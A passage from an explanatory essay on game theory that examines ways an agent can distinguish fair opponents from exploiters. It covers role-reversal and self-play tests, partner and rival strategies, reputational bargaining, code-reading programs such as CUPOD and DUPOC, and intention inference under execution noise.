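A natural test is whether the opponent would accept the same terms with the roles reversed. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a sincere utilitarian chooses Bach in either role, even though Bach gives Row 4 and Column only 1. A player who is utilitarian as Row and egalitarian as Column is choosing whichever rule gives it more. The impartial-welfare filter can't detect this, because it allows both demands.

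But many exploiters would pass this test, because accepting bad terms can be the best response to them. The water seller would also pay $1,000 if he were dying of thirst. A payoff-maximizing extortioner that met a fixed extortioner with a factor of 3 would cooperate in every round and accept 1.91 to the other's 3.73, but this wouldn't show that it considers the terms fair.

Agreeing on the terms first and then assigning the roles by lottery is more reliable than asking what the opponent would think fair in the other role, because a hypothetical answer is easy to fake. In Bach or Stravinsky, a player who might end up in either role expects 2.5 from Bach, 2.25 from a coin toss between the concerts and 2 from Stravinsky, so both players would choose Bach. The lottery removes the temptation to favour one's own role, but it imposes the utilitarian rule, which a sincere egalitarian might reject.

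Another version of the test is to let an opponent play against its own copy. This exposes Press and Dyson's extortioners, which end up defecting against each other, and Bully, which crashes into its copy in Chicken. But it misses M-FOS, the opponent-shaping agent that exploited naive learners but split the surplus equally with its copy. It also misses a program by Moshe Tennenholtz, described in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

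### Partners and rivals

*Partners or Rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) classifies strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by what they guarantee against every opponent. A *partner* is willing to share the payoff from mutual cooperation, but if an opponent holds it below that payoff, the opponent also gets less than that payoff. A *rival* never averages less than its opponent. With the standard payoffs, the generous strategy from the earlier calculations is a partner, and the extortioners are rivals.

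Some exploiters are neither rivals nor partners, so treating rivals as exploiters and partners as fair would miss them. In the opening example, Column alternated between cooperation and defection and took five sixths of the surplus from Row, a cooperator. Column isn't a partner, because it averages more than the payoff from mutual cooperation while holding Row below that payoff. It isn't a rival either, because if it kept alternating against a constant defector, it would average 0.125 to the defector's 0.625.

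A rival, meaning a strategy that avoids falling behind its opponent, can also be fair. Tit for tat never ends up noticeably behind, yet it cooperates with anyone who cooperates. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search for *friendly rivals*, which combine the advantages of partners and rivals. The search covered strategies that remember three rounds and never choose at random, and only a tiny fraction qualified. One of them, CAPRI, outcompeted other strategies in simulated populations under a range of conditions.

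The classes are also hard to identify from play, because they depend on how a strategy would respond to every opponent. Someone who always cooperates with a memory-one player never sees how it responds to defection, so two of its four probabilities remain unknown. In asymmetric games, comparing the players' payoffs is also unreliable, because a player who earns more than its opponent may be getting exactly its fair share.

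### What a costly refusal reveals

An agent can learn more by refusing and watching how the opponent responds. An exploiter that cares about its own payoff and can change course has a reason to ask for less, while an opponent with a sincere but different standard of fairness might hold firm. An adversary welcomes a refusal that hurts the agent.

In Abreu and Gul's model, strategic players also hold firm, at least for a while. *Reputational Bargaining* shows that if an opponent has an initial probability z of being stubborn and a probability F(t) of conceding by time t, then an opponent that hasn't conceded by time t is stubborn with probability z/(1 − F(t)). The table applies this formula to the example with demands of 0.6.

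| Periods of refusal | Standoffs still unresolved | Probability that the opponent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% |
| 15 | 0.25% | nearly 100% |

Most standoffs end before refusal has revealed much. Waiting also reduces the value of conceding, from 0.4 at the start to 0.24 in today's terms after five periods. The hiker in the desert can't risk the test even once.

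An opponent that gives in was not stubborn in Abreu and Gul's sense, but it may not have been exploiting anyone either. A person who honestly believes they deserve 0.6 may still decide that the argument isn't worth continuing. Random refusal avoids some of this difficulty because it can keep the opponent from gaining by unfair claims, whatever its reason for making them.

### Records of play with other partners

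An opponent's dealings with other partners could reveal whether it changes its standard to suit itself. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, a sincere utilitarian always asks for Bach and a sincere egalitarian always asks for Stravinsky. If roles are assigned at random, each asks for its own favourite concert about half the time. A self-serving player asks for its favourite every time, while a sincere player has a 1/32 chance of doing so in all of five games.

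These records are less informative if the agent always has the same role. An employer's dealings with 100 workers don't show what the employer would accept as a worker. An agent that knows others will read its record can also behave fairly in small deals, then take an unfair share in a large one.

Public records may even help exploiters. A strategic player might accept losses in a few early standoffs to convince later partners that it never concedes. In the example above, if partners put the chance that it is stubborn at 10% instead of 5%, its expected payoff would rise by a quarter. To limit this, a record would have to include the terms the player demanded and the roles it had, as well as whether it gave in.

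### Reading the opponent's code

If the opponent is a program, an agent may be able to read its code. Critch and colleagues study programs that read each other's code before playing a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They also apply the idea to human institutions, such as companies that can read each other's bylaws.

They describe two simple designs. Each searches through every possible proof of up to k characters before it moves.

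- **CUPOD (Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection):** It defects only if it finds a proof that the opponent will defect.
- **DUPOC (Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation):** It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. For the same reason, DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. These guarantees hold against every opponent, as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

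CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it can only search for proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it may defect against a cooperative program whose cooperation is too hard to prove.

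When the limit is large enough, two copies of CUPOD defect and two copies of DUPOC cooperate, the reverse of what their names suggest. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. A short proof that two copies of CUPOD will defect would make them defect, so such a proof exists and both copies find it. The same reasoning leads two copies of DUPOC to cooperate. CUPOD would therefore fail the own-copy test even though it never exploits anyone.

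The guarantees cover only exploitation in which one side defects while the other cooperates. They don't cover a program that cooperates but demands 90% of the surplus. In principle, an agent could look for a proof that the opponent would make the same demand in either role, but nobody currently knows how to produce such a proof for a large neural network, whose code is mostly billions of learned numbers. Even with a proof, the agent would still need a standard of fairness to judge the demand.

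Readable code also helps the exploiter, which can work out exactly how much its opponent will accept, or publish a fixed rule and try to secure the leader's outcome.

### Inferring what the opponent intended

An agent that can't read its opponent's code can try to infer the opponent's intentions from its moves. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each intended move has a probability ε of turning into its opposite, so a defection may be deliberate or accidental.

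Suppose an agent believes that its opponent intends to cooperate with probability p. After it sees a defection, the probability that the opponent meant to cooperate is

pε/(pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

The probability of an accident is above one half only if p, the agent's confidence in its opponent's good intentions, is greater than 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, an agent that was 97% confident would put the probability of an accident at 63%, while one that was 90% confident would put it at 32%.

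Mahadew and Shock's agent infers whether moves were intended while it learns how its opponent reacts. They compared it with a similar agent that treats every move as intended, using matches of 5,000 rounds and averaging the results over 30 runs. Against tit for tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better at most noise levels, but the two did about equally well when a quarter of the moves went wrong.

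Two copies of the inferring agent cooperated well when 5% of moves went wrong. But cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15%, and both copies cooperated in only about a quarter of the rounds. They then did worse than two copies of the simpler agent, whose cooperation declined gradually.

The inferring agents hadn't become much worse at recognizing accidents. At every noise level in the table, they could overlook up to two defections in five rounds. The other columns use the estimates they had learned after 500 rounds of play with a copy.

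| Noise | Estimated probability that the other intends to cooperate again | Same, for five rounds in a row | Cooperative opponents correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.4% | 79.0% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 61.4% | 99.1% |
| 15% | 76.1% | 25.5% | 97.3% |

Accidents led to some retaliation, which each agent correctly recognized as deliberate and answered with more retaliation. Accurate inference therefore made the conflict worse. At 15% noise, lasting cooperation had become the less likely explanation of what the agents saw.

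In preliminary tests with 5% noise, agents scored higher when they revised their model of the opponent less often. Those that revised it every 5 rounds averaged 1.83 points, while those that revised it every 50 rounds averaged 2.80. Mutual cooperation without noise would bring 3 points. Mahadew and Shock told the inferring agents the true noise rate, which real agents would usually have to estimate.

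Their agents inferred whether an opponent meant to defect, which is a narrower question than whether it believed its gains were unfair. Knowing an opponent's intentions also did not make the agents fair. With any noise, they learned to defect against the strategy win-stay, lose-shift, which responds by alternating between cooperation and defection. Ignoring the effects of noise, the agent then averages a payoff of 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, while its opponent averages 0.5 instead of 3.
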